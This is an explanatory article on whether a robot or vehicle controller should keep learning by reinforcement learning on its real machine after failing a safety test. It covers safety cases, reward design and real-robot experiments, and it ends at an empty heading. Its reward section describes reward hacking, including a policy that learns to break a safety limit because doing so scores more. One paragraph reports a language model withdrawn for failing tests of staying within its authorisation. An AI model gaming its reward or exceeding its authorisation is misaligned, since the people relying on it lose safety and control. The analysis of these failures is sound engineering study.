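# Letting a system keep learning on its target platform after it fails a safety test there

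## What does it mean to keep a system learning on its platform after it fails a test there?

Engineers can train the controller of a robot, a drone or a vehicle in a simulator instead of writing it by hand. They then test it on the real machine, where it sometimes fails. A robot arm may swing too close to a worker, or a vehicle may brake late. Engineers can respond in several ways, such as improving the simulator or giving the machine an easier job. They can also install the learning procedure alongside the controller and let the machine keep learning from its own experience until it behaves well enough. This learning can happen behind a fence with trained staff watching, or among the people the machine serves, and the two cases are easy to confuse.

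### Policy and learning algorithm

The learning is usually reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each moment the system is in some *state* (for a walking robot, the angles of its joints, the speed of its trunk and the picture from its camera) and takes an *action*, such as a set of motor commands. It then receives a *reward*, a single number that is higher if the robot is still upright than if it has fallen over. The *policy* is the function that turns the state into the action. In practice it is a formula with many adjustable numbers, typically the weights of a neural network. The *learning algorithm* is a separate procedure that uses the rewards to change those numbers so that the policy leads to more reward over the long run.

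A toy example in MathWorks' *Reinforcement Learning with MATLAB*, a teaching text from a software company, makes the division of labour visible. Three squares lie in a row and the program starts on the first. A move that reaches the third square earns 10; the other moves cost 1. The program keeps a table that estimates how much reward each move will bring in the end, with zeros everywhere at the start. Its policy is to pick the move with the higher estimate and to choose at random when they tie. After each move the learning algorithm overwrites one entry:

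new estimate = reward just received + 0.9 × best estimate from the square now reached

In the first run the program happens to go right twice. "Right from the first square" gets −1, because the table does not yet show that the second square is worth reaching, and "right from the second square" gets 10. The second run therefore starts with a move left, for which the estimate is still 0. That move gets the program nowhere and loses a point, so both estimates for the first square are now −1. The program then picks right at random, and the estimate for that move becomes −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. From then on the policy goes right. Over these four moves, the policy's choice in the first square changed from random to "left" and then to "right".

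The policy and the learning algorithm are separate pieces of software, so engineers can install either one without the other on the *target platform*, the physical machine and computer on which the policy will do its job. In one arrangement in MathWorks' *Examine Approaches to Fine Tune a Deployed Policy*, the policy runs on a small control board while the learning algorithm runs on a desktop computer and sends the policy new parameter values from time to time. If the surroundings are hard to model or slowly changing, MathWorks' textbook recommends putting both on the target, with the option of turning learning on or off.

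### From the simulator to release

Reinforcement learning can take thousands or millions of attempts, and an untrained walking robot will fall over in many of them. Most training therefore happens in simulation, where attempts run faster than real time and nothing breaks. The steps after that are fairly settled. In MathWorks' *Generate Policy Block for Deployment*, the developer trains the agent, which consists of a policy and a learning algorithm, then extracts the policy and leaves the learning algorithm out of the remaining steps. The developer simulates the policy alone, turns it into code, simulates the code, and only then puts it on hardware for testing. An intermediate option is to run the code on a dedicated processor while everything else stays simulated.

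Before release comes verification, the attempt to show that the policy meets its safety requirements. Some of this is mathematical. In the pipeline that *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) sets out, a solver takes a finished policy and a safety property and returns a counterexample, a guarantee about which states the system can reach, or a list of unsafe regions. Much of it is plain testing, and a worked case from Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, gives the flavour. Their simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most one mission in ten. Over 500 random trials it reached the goal 60.8% of the time, averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 5.4% of missions. Then the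 verification team ran 250 trials that began right beside the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the policy failed on two of the three counts. (Even the first result is weaker than it looks, since an average of 15.5 leaves room for plenty of missions above 20.)

All of that happened in a simulator. The *in-situ test* is the same kind of check on the target platform, in its real surroundings. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, ask for a controlled setting with extra monitoring. They prefer the actual target system to a simulation wherever practical, because effects like wear, friction and sensor noise are very hard to simulate. If the policy passes, the developer releases it, normally as a *frozen policy*, which stays the same in use until the developer releases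 a new version. MathWorks' *Reinforcement Learning* describes the policy at this point as a standalone decision-making system.

### Why the real machine behaves differently

A policy can pass every simulated test and fail in situ because the simulator leaves things out. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two ideas that people often blur. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The *performance gap* is what that difference does to a given policy, and they define it as

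performance gap = | J(simulation) − J(reality) |

where J is the total reward the policy can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. They add that nobody needs to remove the reality gap entirely, or could. A policy that is robust enough will work anyway.

Motor friction shows how the gap turns into a failed test. In a common setup the policy chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simple control law converts it into a twisting force, or torque:

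torque = K × (target angle − actual angle) − D × joint speed

*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) explains that in the simulator this torque appears at the joint at once and in full. A real joint has static friction, which resists the start of movement. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists it among the actuator effects that simulators often simplify or omit, along with play in the gears and delay in the motor. Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that K is 20 newton-metres per radian and the joint needs 0.5 newton-metres to start moving. If the joint comes to rest within 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 radians of its target, about 1.4 degrees, the commanded torque is too weak to move it and it stays there. On an arm one metre long, that leaves the hand up to 2.5 centimetres out of place. The same command in the simulator brings the hand exactly to its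 target (ignoring gravity). If the safety requirement is that the hand stay within 2 centimetres of its planned position next to a worker, a policy with the same weights passes in the simulator and can fail in the workshop.

The gap is often milder than this. Brian Douglas, a control engineer at MathWorks, trained a policy in simulation to balance a small motor-driven pendulum, and it held the pendulum steady after about 1,200 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning on Hardware, explained by Brian Douglas*, the policy also worked on the real device, with a slight wobble. Whether a wobble matters depends on the requirement. The performance gap is a poor guide to this because it compares average reward. A policy might earn nearly the same reward on both platforms and still break a safety rule more often on the real one.

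### Learning under supervision and learning in service

*Supervised on-platform learning* takes place on the real machine before release, with trained staff present at a site they control. (This is unrelated to "supervised learning" in machine learning, which means training on labelled examples.) *In-service learning* continues while the system does its real job among users or bystanders. Both may use the same algorithm.

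The risks differ because reinforcement learning has to try actions whose results nobody knows yet. When Douglas trained a pendulum policy from scratch on the hardware, the early attempts involved random commands, a jittering motor and occasional knocks against the power cord. On a workbench, this might ruin a cable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace (2024)* notes that trial and error on an aircraft in use could endanger the lives of those on board. A policy already trained in simulation will not act as randomly as an untrained one, but in the case considered here it has just failed a safety test.

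When the learning happens matters as much as whether people are present. At a controlled site, staff can stop the machine, switch learning off, freeze the resulting policy and repeat the in-situ test before anyone relies on the machine. Once the machine is in service, an updated policy may already be steering it past people before anyone has tested that policy. Also, if a manufacturer sells a thousand vehicles and each one learns from its own driving, there are soon a thousand different policies on the road. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) lists controlling this diversity across a fleet as an open problem.

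Learning under supervision on a test track can still leave a reality gap, though a smaller one, because the policy may meet conditions in service that it never met on the track. Developers can also reduce the risk of learning in service. A *gated update* is a learned change that takes effect only after it passes a defined check, and *rollback* returns the machine to an earlier version of the policy. With *runtime assurance*, a monitor checks the policy's actions during operation and overrides the unsafe ones, often by passing control to a *fallback controller*, a simpler controller that engineers have assured separately. A regulator may also approve a *change plan* in advance, which sets out what changes the developer may make and how to check each of them. Still, any unsafe behavior that these safeguards miss in service affects people who did not agree to supervise an experiment.

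### What the failed test does to the safety case

In many industries the developer has to write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In Hawkins and colleagues' pattern for a learned component, the claim about deployment depends on two others: that the component meets its safety requirements once it is part of the real system, and that it will keep meeting them throughout operation. A failed in-situ test shows that the first of these claims is false, however good the simulated results are.

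The failure can also cast doubt on results from other scenarios. Where developers rely on simulation for their integration tests, the same pattern requires them to show that the simulator represents the real system well enough. The sticking joint is evidence that it doesn't. The friction affects every movement the arm makes, including those tested only in simulation.

When the developer turns learning on, the weights change, and the policy changes with them. The central difficulty with the proposal is that the evidence in the safety case describes the policy from before this change. Mannucci (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, notes that safety, timeliness and robustness properties can all become invalid when a system learns during operation. In the toy example, somebody who tested the program between its two runs would have recorded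 that it goes left from the first square, and that record would have been wrong two moves later.

That change was an improvement, as most changes hopefully are. But the learning algorithm improves reward, and Imrie and colleagues stress that verification has to look beyond the reward function because a policy can score well while doing something undesirable. It is also hard to argue that a small change to the weights leaves the rest of the behaviour unchanged. *Overcoming the Practical Challenges of Reinforcement Learning* (Douglas, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to bring a motor from 0 to 100 revolutions per minute. Even if the network has stopped learning and the motor behaves in a perfectly regular way, nobody can be certain without a test that the network will manage 0 to 150.

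When the system learns further, its earlier test results, both failures and passes, go out of date. The updated policy may well meet the requirement that the old one broke, but it may also have lost something the old one did correctly, and only new evidence can show whether either has happened. Another option is to gather evidence about the learner instead of about each policy it produces. *Testing the Plasticity of RL Based Systems (2022)* goes in this direction, with tests meant to show whether a system can safely learn in the field at all.

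### Whether any standard recommends it

Under the assurance guidance, a developer whose system fails a test returns to development. Hawkins and colleagues have the team revisit the training, the data or even the requirements, depending on the kind of failure. Ashmore and colleagues likewise return a model that fails verification to the data or learning stage. Aljalbout and colleagues, who write for roboticists rather than safety assessors, end their recipe with a real-world evaluation, after which the developer adjusts the simulator and retrains.

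This literature includes learning on the machine itself as part of training. Imrie and colleagues allow further learning on the physical system after simulation, to fine-tune for the gap between simulation and reality. They hold it to the same data requirements as the rest of the training, and independent verification still follows. Hawkins and colleagues mention a lane-following system that experienced drivers test and tune on designated tracks before it goes on public roads. In both examples, the system learns on the platform under supervision, or does something close to it. Neither example covers releasing a system that has failed and letting it learn among users. The omission from the 2021 guidance carries limited weight, though, because that guidance is mainly for models that learn offline from labelled data.

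The strongest endorsement comes from the MathWorks textbook, which calls finishing the training on physical hardware the only option for fixing a policy that an imperfect simulator has left slightly wrong. MathWorks's own material shows that this is an overstatement. Elsewhere, the same book advises developers to redesign the agent or the environment model and train again, and the later account of Douglas's pendulum presents a better model as an alternative to further learning on hardware. The textbook is also a vendor's teaching material, and none of these works is a standard, so they can't establish what the standards for aircraft or cars require. A developer can cite them to support continued learning after a failed test, but only before release and with the verification still to come.

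## What does a failed test show, and what can be done next?

Whether more learning is a sensible response to a failed test depends on why the policy failed, and the test result alone rarely shows why. The simulated delivery vehicle from Imrie and colleagues is a good example because their paper describes the vehicle's reward, sensors and training as well as its scores. The vehicle had to reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide in at most 10% of missions. It failed the first two requirements when it started close to the obstacle.

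### What the vehicle's results can support

The development team planned an initial 500 training *episodes*, each a complete attempt at a mission. The team tested the resulting policy, then passed it to a separate verification team for two more tests.

| Test | Trials | Reached the goal (95% interval) | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development team, random starts | 1,000 | 60.2% (57.2 to 63.2%) | 15.9 | 7.6% |
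| Verification team, random starts | 500 | 60.8% (56.5 to 65.1%) | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification team, starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% (51.5 to 63.7%) | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The intervals do not appear in the paper. They follow from its figures by the usual approximation:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of trials)

For 304 successes in 500 trials, this gives 60.8% plus or minus 4.3 points. Over many repeats of the test, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the policy's true success rate. All three intervals in the table contain 60%, so neither the random trials nor the trials near the obstacle show whether the vehicle meets the goal requirement. The interval for the difference in success rate runs from about −4 to +11 points, so it's also unclear whether starting near the obstacle lowers the success rate.

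The verification team also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's journeys, and the model gave a success rate of 60.4%. (The printed formulas for this step swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, but the intended meaning is clear from the text.) If we treat that figure as a plain proportion, the interval is still about 59 to 62%. Distinguishing 60.8% from 60% would take about 14,000 trials.

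The collision result near the obstacle is just as uncertain. The vehicle passed the test with 19 collisions in 250 trials, but the interval for its collision rate runs from about 4% to 11%.

The requirement on time in unsafe zones seems to limit every mission to 20 steps. The average was 23.5, so at least one mission went over 20, and on that reading no statistics are needed to show that the vehicle broke the requirement. The goal requirement is a probability over missions in general, so a policy could satisfy it overall and still fall below 60% from a few awkward starting positions. Imrie and colleagues read it more strictly and count the 57.6% as a failure. A team should choose between the two readings before it runs the test.

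Imrie and colleagues advise the team to return to the stage at which it plans the training and the tests.

### Which failures more learning can repair

In the 500 random trials, 304 missions reached the goal and 27 ended in a collision. The other 169, about a third, presumably ran out of energy, since that is the only other way a mission can end in the development team's test plan. The vehicle has enough energy for 250 steps, but successful missions in the development team's test used only 89 on average. So the vehicle tends to reach the goal fairly quickly or not at all, and it may be getting stuck or circling in some layouts. Several causes could produce this pattern, and they need different repairs.

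One possible cause of the failure is too little experience. The training plan placed every object at random, so few episodes began beside the obstacle. If the arena is three metres square (an assumed size), the ring between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle covers under 2% of it, and about nine of 500 episodes would start there. The vehicle also passes obstacles in the middle of missions, so it had more practice than those starts alone provided. Still, successes were continuing to rise during training, as one would expect of a policy with more to learn. The natural remedy is more training, preferably with extra starts near the obstacle, which a simulator can easily supply.

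Missing information is harder to fix. The vehicle's policy receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. They don't include the remaining energy or the number of steps already spent in unsafe zones. A vehicle that has used 19 of its 20 permitted steps can have the same readings as one that has used none, and the policy must treat both alike. Further learning can only find the best compromise between the two cases. The policy could meet the limit by avoiding unsafe zones altogether, but if a layout makes that impractical, the developers have to add a step counter to the policy's inputs and retrain it. On a real machine, the missing information might be the presence of a glass door that the camera cannot detect.

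A reality gap is the strongest reason to keep learning on the platform, because the real machine has the properties the simulator left out. The robot arm with the sticking joint could learn to aim slightly beyond the position it needs, so that the motor overcomes the friction. This works only if the policy's inputs include the joint's actual angle and the reward penalises the remaining error. A reality gap cannot explain the delivery vehicle's failure, because its developers trained and tested it in the same simulator.

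Sometimes the requirement is wrong. The limit of 20 steps came from a hazard analysis, which found that around 20 steps or more could put the cargo at substantial risk. If better measurements showed that the cargo tolerates 40 steps, the developers should change the requirement, not the policy. That change requires evidence about the cargo, which the vehicle's failure does not provide.

Finally, the policy may have failed by chance. The right response is then to run more trials of the same policy, because further learning would replace a policy that may have been acceptable with an untested one. The team has to fix the number of extra trials beforehand, though. A policy with a true success rate of 58% has a better than one in four chance of scoring at least 60% in 250 trials, so a team that allows itself three attempts at the test will probably pass it.

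### When the reward is wrong

A wrong reward deserves separate treatment because further learning can then make the system less safe. The delivery vehicle's reward at each step is

reward = scale × (reduction in distance to the goal) − penalty

where the penalty is 0.1 in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle. The printed formula actually subtracts a negative penalty, which would pay the vehicle 10 for a crash. The text calls it a deterrent, so this is surely a slip on the page. But with that sign in the software, better learning would mean more crashes.

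Even with the right sign, this reward fits the safety requirement poorly. The requirement sets a sharp limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the reward subtracts the same 0.1 for the 21st such step as for the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle starts 2 metres from its goal, progress is rewarded at 10 per metre, and each step counts for 1% less than the step before. A direct route takes 60 steps, and the middle 25 are in unsafe zones. A detour takes 120 steps and avoids the zones. If progress is even along both routes, the direct one earns about 15.1 for progress and loses 1.9 in penalties, for a total of 13.2. The detour earns 11.7, so the route that breaks the limit gets the higher reward.

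The direct route breaks the safety limit but earns more reward than the detour. A half-trained policy may sometimes take the detour only because the learning algorithm hasn't yet found the more rewarding choice. As learning continues, more missions go straight through the unsafe zones. The total reward rises, so the progress chart shows improvement while safety gets worse. Moving the learning to the real vehicle would not help, because the software there would calculate the reward with the same formula.

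Doubling the penalty to 0.2 lowers the direct route's score to about 11.4, so the detour scores higher. But if the penalty is raised to 1.0, the direct route scores about −3.4, while a vehicle that stands still outside the zones scores zero. In a layout without a clear detour, waiting until the energy runs out then scores higher than taking the direct route. Something similar may explain the third of missions that ended without an arrival or a crash, although the published results aren't enough to confirm it.

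Imrie and colleagues mention the *constrained Markov decision process*, which avoids a fixed penalty. The developer keeps the safety cost separate from the reward and looks for the policy that earns the highest reward while keeping the expected total cost under a limit. During training, the algorithm adjusts how heavily the cost counts. This fits the requirement better than a fixed penalty does, but not exactly, because a limit of 20 on the expected number of steps still allows half the missions to take 10 steps and the other half 30.

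Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy scores well by doing something its designers didn't want. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse. It still reaches its goal, but reversing could be dangerous depending on how it carries the cargo. None of the three requirements rules out reversing, so the vehicle would pass a retest against them. Imrie and colleagues suggest that such a discovery may mean the requirements lack the detail developers need to write a suitable reward. A team that finds such a fault should switch learning off until it has corrected the reward.

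### Carrying evidence from the simulator to the platform

The vehicle was tested only in a simulator, so the results don't show how well evidence from simulation carries over to a real machine. Imrie and colleagues treat the simulator as a source of data and hold it to the same standards as any training data. It must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the conditions in which the machine will work, and give the policy inputs that match those from the real sensors. The training plan must also make the learner explore widely and return to important situations often enough.

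The 2025 paper states that the simulator in its example captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This is a fair shortcut in a worked example, but a developer with a real vehicle would struggle to support that claim. The paper explains what developers should show about a simulator but leaves a demonstration with a physical robot to future work, so it does not test whether developers can show it.

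After a failed in-situ test, engineers can check the simulator by replaying the motor commands recorded on the machine and comparing the movements. In the sticking-joint example, a torque of 0.4 newton-metres would move the simulated joint but not the real one. The policy isn't involved in this comparison, so a mismatch suggests that the simulator is inaccurate. Engineers can also run the policy in the simulator from the positions in which the real machine failed. If it fails there too, they can study and repair the fault without putting anyone at risk. If it passes many times in the simulator but keeps failing on the machine, a reality gap is the likely explanation.

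These checks depend on good records. Imrie and colleagues want the log of erroneous behaviour to cover sequences of states, because the action that caused a failure may come well before the failure. For example, a vehicle that hits an obstacle at step 80 may have made its mistake at step 60.

Once the developers have retrained the policy, they need to know how much of the old safety case they can keep. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) address the related problem of retraining a model offline when the system is already in operation. They say current practice calls for a full assessment and a new safety case after any retraining, and they would like the work to be proportionate to the change. For example, developers who freeze most of a network and retrain only some of its layers might reuse the evidence about the frozen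 part and the older data.

Partly reassessing a model that learns incrementally would save a lot of effort, but Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for doing so. Suppose a failed test leads a team to correct the friction in its simulator. The team can probably keep its hazard analysis and safety requirements, but it still has to check the simulator again, retrain the policy and repeat all the tests.

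### Choosing a response

A developer with a failed policy has at least seven options.

| Response | Most useful when | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain in a better simulator | Engineers can measure what the simulator left out, or training rarely covered the failing situations | The simulator may still omit something else |
| Retrain offline on platform data | The machine has already recorded the situations that matter | The records cover only actions that somebody or something has already tried |
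| Narrow the permitted conditions | Failures cluster in situations that staff or software can recognise | The machine does less, and may drift outside the conditions unnoticed |
| Add an override | A simple check can detect danger in time and a safe action exists | The policy is no better at its task |
| Learn under supervision | The simulator cannot reproduce the cause, and staff can stop the machine safely | Learning is slow, and the site may differ from real use |
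| Learn in service | The important conditions occur only in real use | Mistakes can hurt users and bystanders |
| Abandon the policy or the project | The sensors or the task rule out a safe policy, or repair costs too much | Users lose whatever the machine would have offered |

There is no accepted procedure for choosing what to do after a failed test. Picardi and colleagues say that developers have no guidance even on the narrower question of whether to collect new data, label the existing data in finer categories or restrict what the safety case covers. For a policy trained in simulation, Douglas bases the choice on how well engineers can model the surroundings, how hard it is to reset the machine between attempts, and how much hardware safety matters. Those criteria are sensible for a pendulum on a workbench, but for a machine near people, the cause of the failure and the number of people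 at risk should be considered first.

Retraining in simulation is worth trying early because it exposes nobody to the learning process. Developers can sometimes do it without an exact model of the missing effect by using *domain randomisation*, one of the options Douglas lists. They vary the simulator's properties during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. For the sticking joint, they might randomly set the torque needed to start a movement between 0.2 and 0.8 newton-metres. If the real value is 0.5, the policy will have trained on values above and below it. But varying the friction may not help at all if the actual problem is play in the gears and the simulator doesn't include any.

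Offline retraining also leaves the machine switched off. Douglas recommends learning from data produced by people or another controller, mainly as a starting point for later training. The failed tests also provide data, but they may contain little about the actions that would have worked. If the old policy never aimed beyond the required position, the recordings show the joint sticking but never coming free. Someone has to try a larger command on the machine, perhaps with a hand-written controller.

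Narrowing the conditions of use can be quick. The delivery vehicle's operator could forbid missions that begin within 0.3 metres of the obstacle, but the vehicle might still come that close on the way to its goal. Picardi and colleagues describe a speech recogniser whose safety case rests on training data from adults. Restricting it to adult users depends on how well a monitor detects when a child is speaking. The developers also have to rewrite the safety case for the narrower use, and a person has to judge whether the restriction removes the problem.

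An override addresses a different part of the failure, the collisions. Imrie and colleagues suggest adding one if the vehicle fails its deployment tests, to replace dangerous actions with a predefined safe action. If an override had prevented all 27 collisions in the random trials and every one of those missions had then succeeded, the success rate would have risen from 60.8% to 66.2%. The 169 missions that presumably ran out of energy would still have failed. In practice, an override that stops the vehicle near obstacles might cause more missions to run out of energy.

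Developers can also abandon one version and keep working on the underlying system. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model, in September 2026 after it fell short in internal tests of whether it stayed within its authorisation. The company hoped to reuse the base model for later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor nearly two months later. With in-service learning, OpenAI would instead have released the failed model and tried to improve it while people used it.

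For a robot or vehicle, learning under supervision is most attractive when the reward, the sensors and the requirement are sound, and the remaining fault appears only on the real machine. Douglas notes that a policy trained in simulation already behaves roughly as it should, so further training on hardware is quicker and puts less stress on the machine than starting from nothing. Experiments on real robots have to establish whether this further training also removes a safety failure.

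The fact that some conditions occur only in real use does not by itself justify learning in service. A developer could release a frozen policy with narrower permitted conditions and a reliable override, record what happens, and retrain offline. This would supply much of the same data without letting an untested policy act on anyone. Learning in service has a clearer advantage when conditions change faster than the developer can retrain and test, or when the system has to try new actions in the real setting, although trying them among users is also the main danger.

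## How does learning continue on the platform, and does it repair the failure?

To let a machine keep learning after a failed in-situ test, engineers have to put back the learning software they left out of the tested version. They need a *replay buffer*, which stores the machine's experience, and usually a *critic*, a second neural network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. (The table in the three-square example was a very small critic.) The learning algorithm uses the stored experience to correct the critic, then uses the critic to improve the policy. This takes memory and computing power that a robot may not have, and the robot's commands must still arrive on time while it learns.

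### Where the learner runs

MathWorks compares three ways of dividing the work. The simplest keeps both the policy and the learner on a desktop computer. The target platform sends its sensor readings to the desktop over a network and carries out the actions it receives. Their timing is unreliable, because an ordinary desktop operating system does not guarantee when a program will run, and network delays vary. Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, sent their four-legged robot new joint targets 33 times a second, or about every 30 milliseconds. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, such a robot would miss three targets in a row, which could make it fall.

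An arm working above a table can tolerate more delay. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots send camera images to a policy in a data centre, and each reply contains a short sequence of movements. A late reply mostly slows the arm down. But if the robot's software fails and restarts before the reply arrives, the movements may no longer fit the scene. The system therefore labels each request with the identity of the program that sent it, and discards any reply to a program that has since stopped.

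The second arrangement puts the policy and the learner on the machine's own board. These boards usually have predictable timing, and the machine can learn out of network range. But a typical board lacks the memory and computing power to run the learner, especially if the algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from experience that earlier versions of the policy produced. How serious the shortage is depends largely on the sensors. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one attempt at packaging a phone produces 1.58 gigabytes of data, and each robot finishes an attempt about every four minutes, so ten hours of one robot's practice would fill roughly 240 gigabytes. Smith and colleagues' walking policy uses joint angles and body orientation but no camera, and by a rough count, two hours of its experience would fit in one gigabyte.

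In the third arrangement, with the policy on the board and the learner on a separate computer, the policy never waits for the learner. The policy in use is always somewhat behind the learner, and if the link fails, the machine keeps running with the parameters it has. The link now has to carry a large volume of data, but delay matters much less. If 96 robots each upload 1.58 gigabytes every four minutes, they need about 5 gigabits per second, a sixth of what the link in the 96-robot system can carry.

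| Arrangement | Timing | Memory and computing | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and learner on a remote computer | Hard to guarantee, so it suits slow machines | Plenty | Every action depends on the link |
| Policy and learner on the machine's board | Predictable, if learning cannot delay control | Often too little, especially with camera data | None needed |
| Policy on the board, learner elsewhere | Predictable | Plenty for the learner | Large uploads and occasional new parameters |

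### From one movement to a new policy

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the third arrangement in *Learning while Deploying*, with 16 two-armed robots made by AGIBOT. The robots restocked groceries, packed shoes and prepared drinks.

A robot making tea is about to pour. Three cameras and the joint sensors supply the state, and the policy turns it into 30 actions covering one second of movement. The robot pours, and its software records the state before the pour, the actions, the reward and the state afterwards. The reward is 0 because the robot gets a 1 only when it completes the whole task. If an operator takes over during the pour, the software records the operator's actions instead of the policy's.

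The robot keeps the record until the attempt ends, typically after three to five minutes, and then uploads the whole attempt with a label for success or failure. In an eight-hour run, half of the attempts were available to the learner within 41 seconds and 99% within 148 seconds. The attempts went into the replay buffer, and the learner trains on small batches of records drawn about equally from these new attempts and older data.

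When the pour comes up in a batch, the learner first corrects the critic. It calculates

target = reward + 0.997 × estimated value of the state after the pour

where 0.997 is the small discount for one second's delay. If the critic rated the pour at 0.50 and the state after it at 0.80 (both invented figures), the target is about 0.80, and the critic raises its rating of the pour part of the way towards that. It's the same calculation as in the three-square example. The difference is that a neural network has no separate entry for each action, so the correction also changes its ratings of similar pours, and perhaps of some quite different ones.

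The learner then adjusts the policy to favour actions that the critic rates highly. In its ideal form, the rule is

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(critic's rating / 2)

The reference is a fixed policy that imitates human demonstrations. Suppose it is equally likely to choose either of two pours, which the critic rates at 0.8 and 0.5. The new policy should choose the higher-rated pour about 1.16 times as often as the other, since exp(0.3 / 2) ≈ 1.16. This keeps the new policy close to demonstrated behaviour. It also limits the repair, because an action that the reference almost never chooses will remain rare even if it would fix the failure.

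The learner published new parameters after every 50 training steps. Half of the downloads took 38 seconds or less, and each robot switched to the new version when it finished its current attempt. One pour could therefore affect the behaviour of all 16 robots within minutes.

### Where a gate and a rollback fit

The algorithm in Wang and colleagues' paper includes no test of a new version before the robots receive it. The natural place to add one is just before the learner publishes the version. The learner would produce a candidate, the developer would test it in a simulator or on a robot at a controlled site, and the other robots would keep the last approved version until the candidate passed.

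A second check should screen records before they enter the replay buffer and reject any with a broken camera or a wrong label. Wrong labels are a realistic concern. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier to decide whether their robot had finished its task. It was right more than 95% of the time, but could still give a few false rewards in every hundred judgements. Before changing policy, the robot can make a last check that it is standing still and that the download is complete.

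A gate slows learning. If each candidate had to complete 250 five-minute trials, testing it would occupy all 16 robots for about 1.3 hours, and their practice runs lasted only four hours. An off-policy algorithm can keep learning in the meantime from the approved version's behavior, but that data is little help in predicting how newer candidates would behave.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, worked in batches instead. They collected several hundred attempts with one version of the policy, retrained it on a separate computer, and put the new version on the robots. They chose batches for convenience and would like to move to continuous updates. But batches are much easier for a safety assessor to handle, because there are only one or two new versions to test.

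A robot that keeps its old parameters can return to its old behaviour at once, even without a network. But the critic and the replay buffer still contain whatever produced the bad update, so the learner may soon produce it again. A full rollback must also restore the critic and remove the offending data. Wang and colleagues' system numbers each snapshot of its training data, and the 96-robot system marks each action with the version of the policy that computed it. Both kinds of record would help engineers find the source of a bad update.

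### A simulated gait on real ground

Smith and colleagues' experiment is five years old, but it comes closest to the case considered here. They trained walking policies in a simulator, on flat ground, and the policies failed on the real robot. On a lawn, the forward gait hardly moved the robot and the backward gait tended to trip it. With a sideways gait, the robot twitched violently on carpet, a doormat and memory foam, and fell before completing the movement.

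The robot then practised on the lawn, and after less than two hours it paced forwards and backwards with very few failures. On each indoor surface, it learned to step sideways without stumbling in less than two and a half hours, including time for battery changes and malfunctions. It needed little help because a separate recovery policy stood it up after each fall. This policy also came from the simulator, worked every time and did not change during practice. A person only had to carry the robot back when it wandered out of its area.

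The gaits clearly improved, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the results. Smith and colleagues scored the robot by how closely it copied a recorded movement, with half the weight on its joint angles, and compared the average score over ten trials before and after practice. They did not publish a count of falls. A safety requirement such as "at most one fall per kilometre" would need a different test.

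They also used simulation to compare further learning with two kinds of policy that adjust to new conditions by methods learned in advance. These policies did well on ground like that in their training but poorly on rough or very slippery ground, where further learning kept improving the gait. This is a fair argument for learning on the platform when the simulator has missed something. But a developer who discovers that the ground is slippery can also add slippery ground to the simulator, and the experiment did not test that option.

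### Removing one known fault

The later experiments mostly begin with policies trained on real robots. Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, started from a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It had learned largely from human demonstrations. One of its faults was that the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down when the shirt lay on the table in a certain position.

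The robots practised in two rounds of 600 attempts, with people judging the results but not correcting the movements. The attempts took at most about 67 robot-hours, since each was limited to 200 seconds. The final policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This is good evidence that practice can remove a known fault without anyone demonstrating the right movement. But the test used only one shirt in one starting position, and the developers had a success label that captured exactly what they wanted. A team whose robot sometimes swings too close to a worker would first have to measure that distance reliably.

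The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, where practice roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and for folding varied laundry. The espresso score at least includes some mishaps, because dropping the filter holder or spilling the coffee counts as a failure. But taking longer than 200 seconds also counts, so the lower failure rate could mean that the robot got faster, not that it spilled less.

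### How much of the repair comes from people

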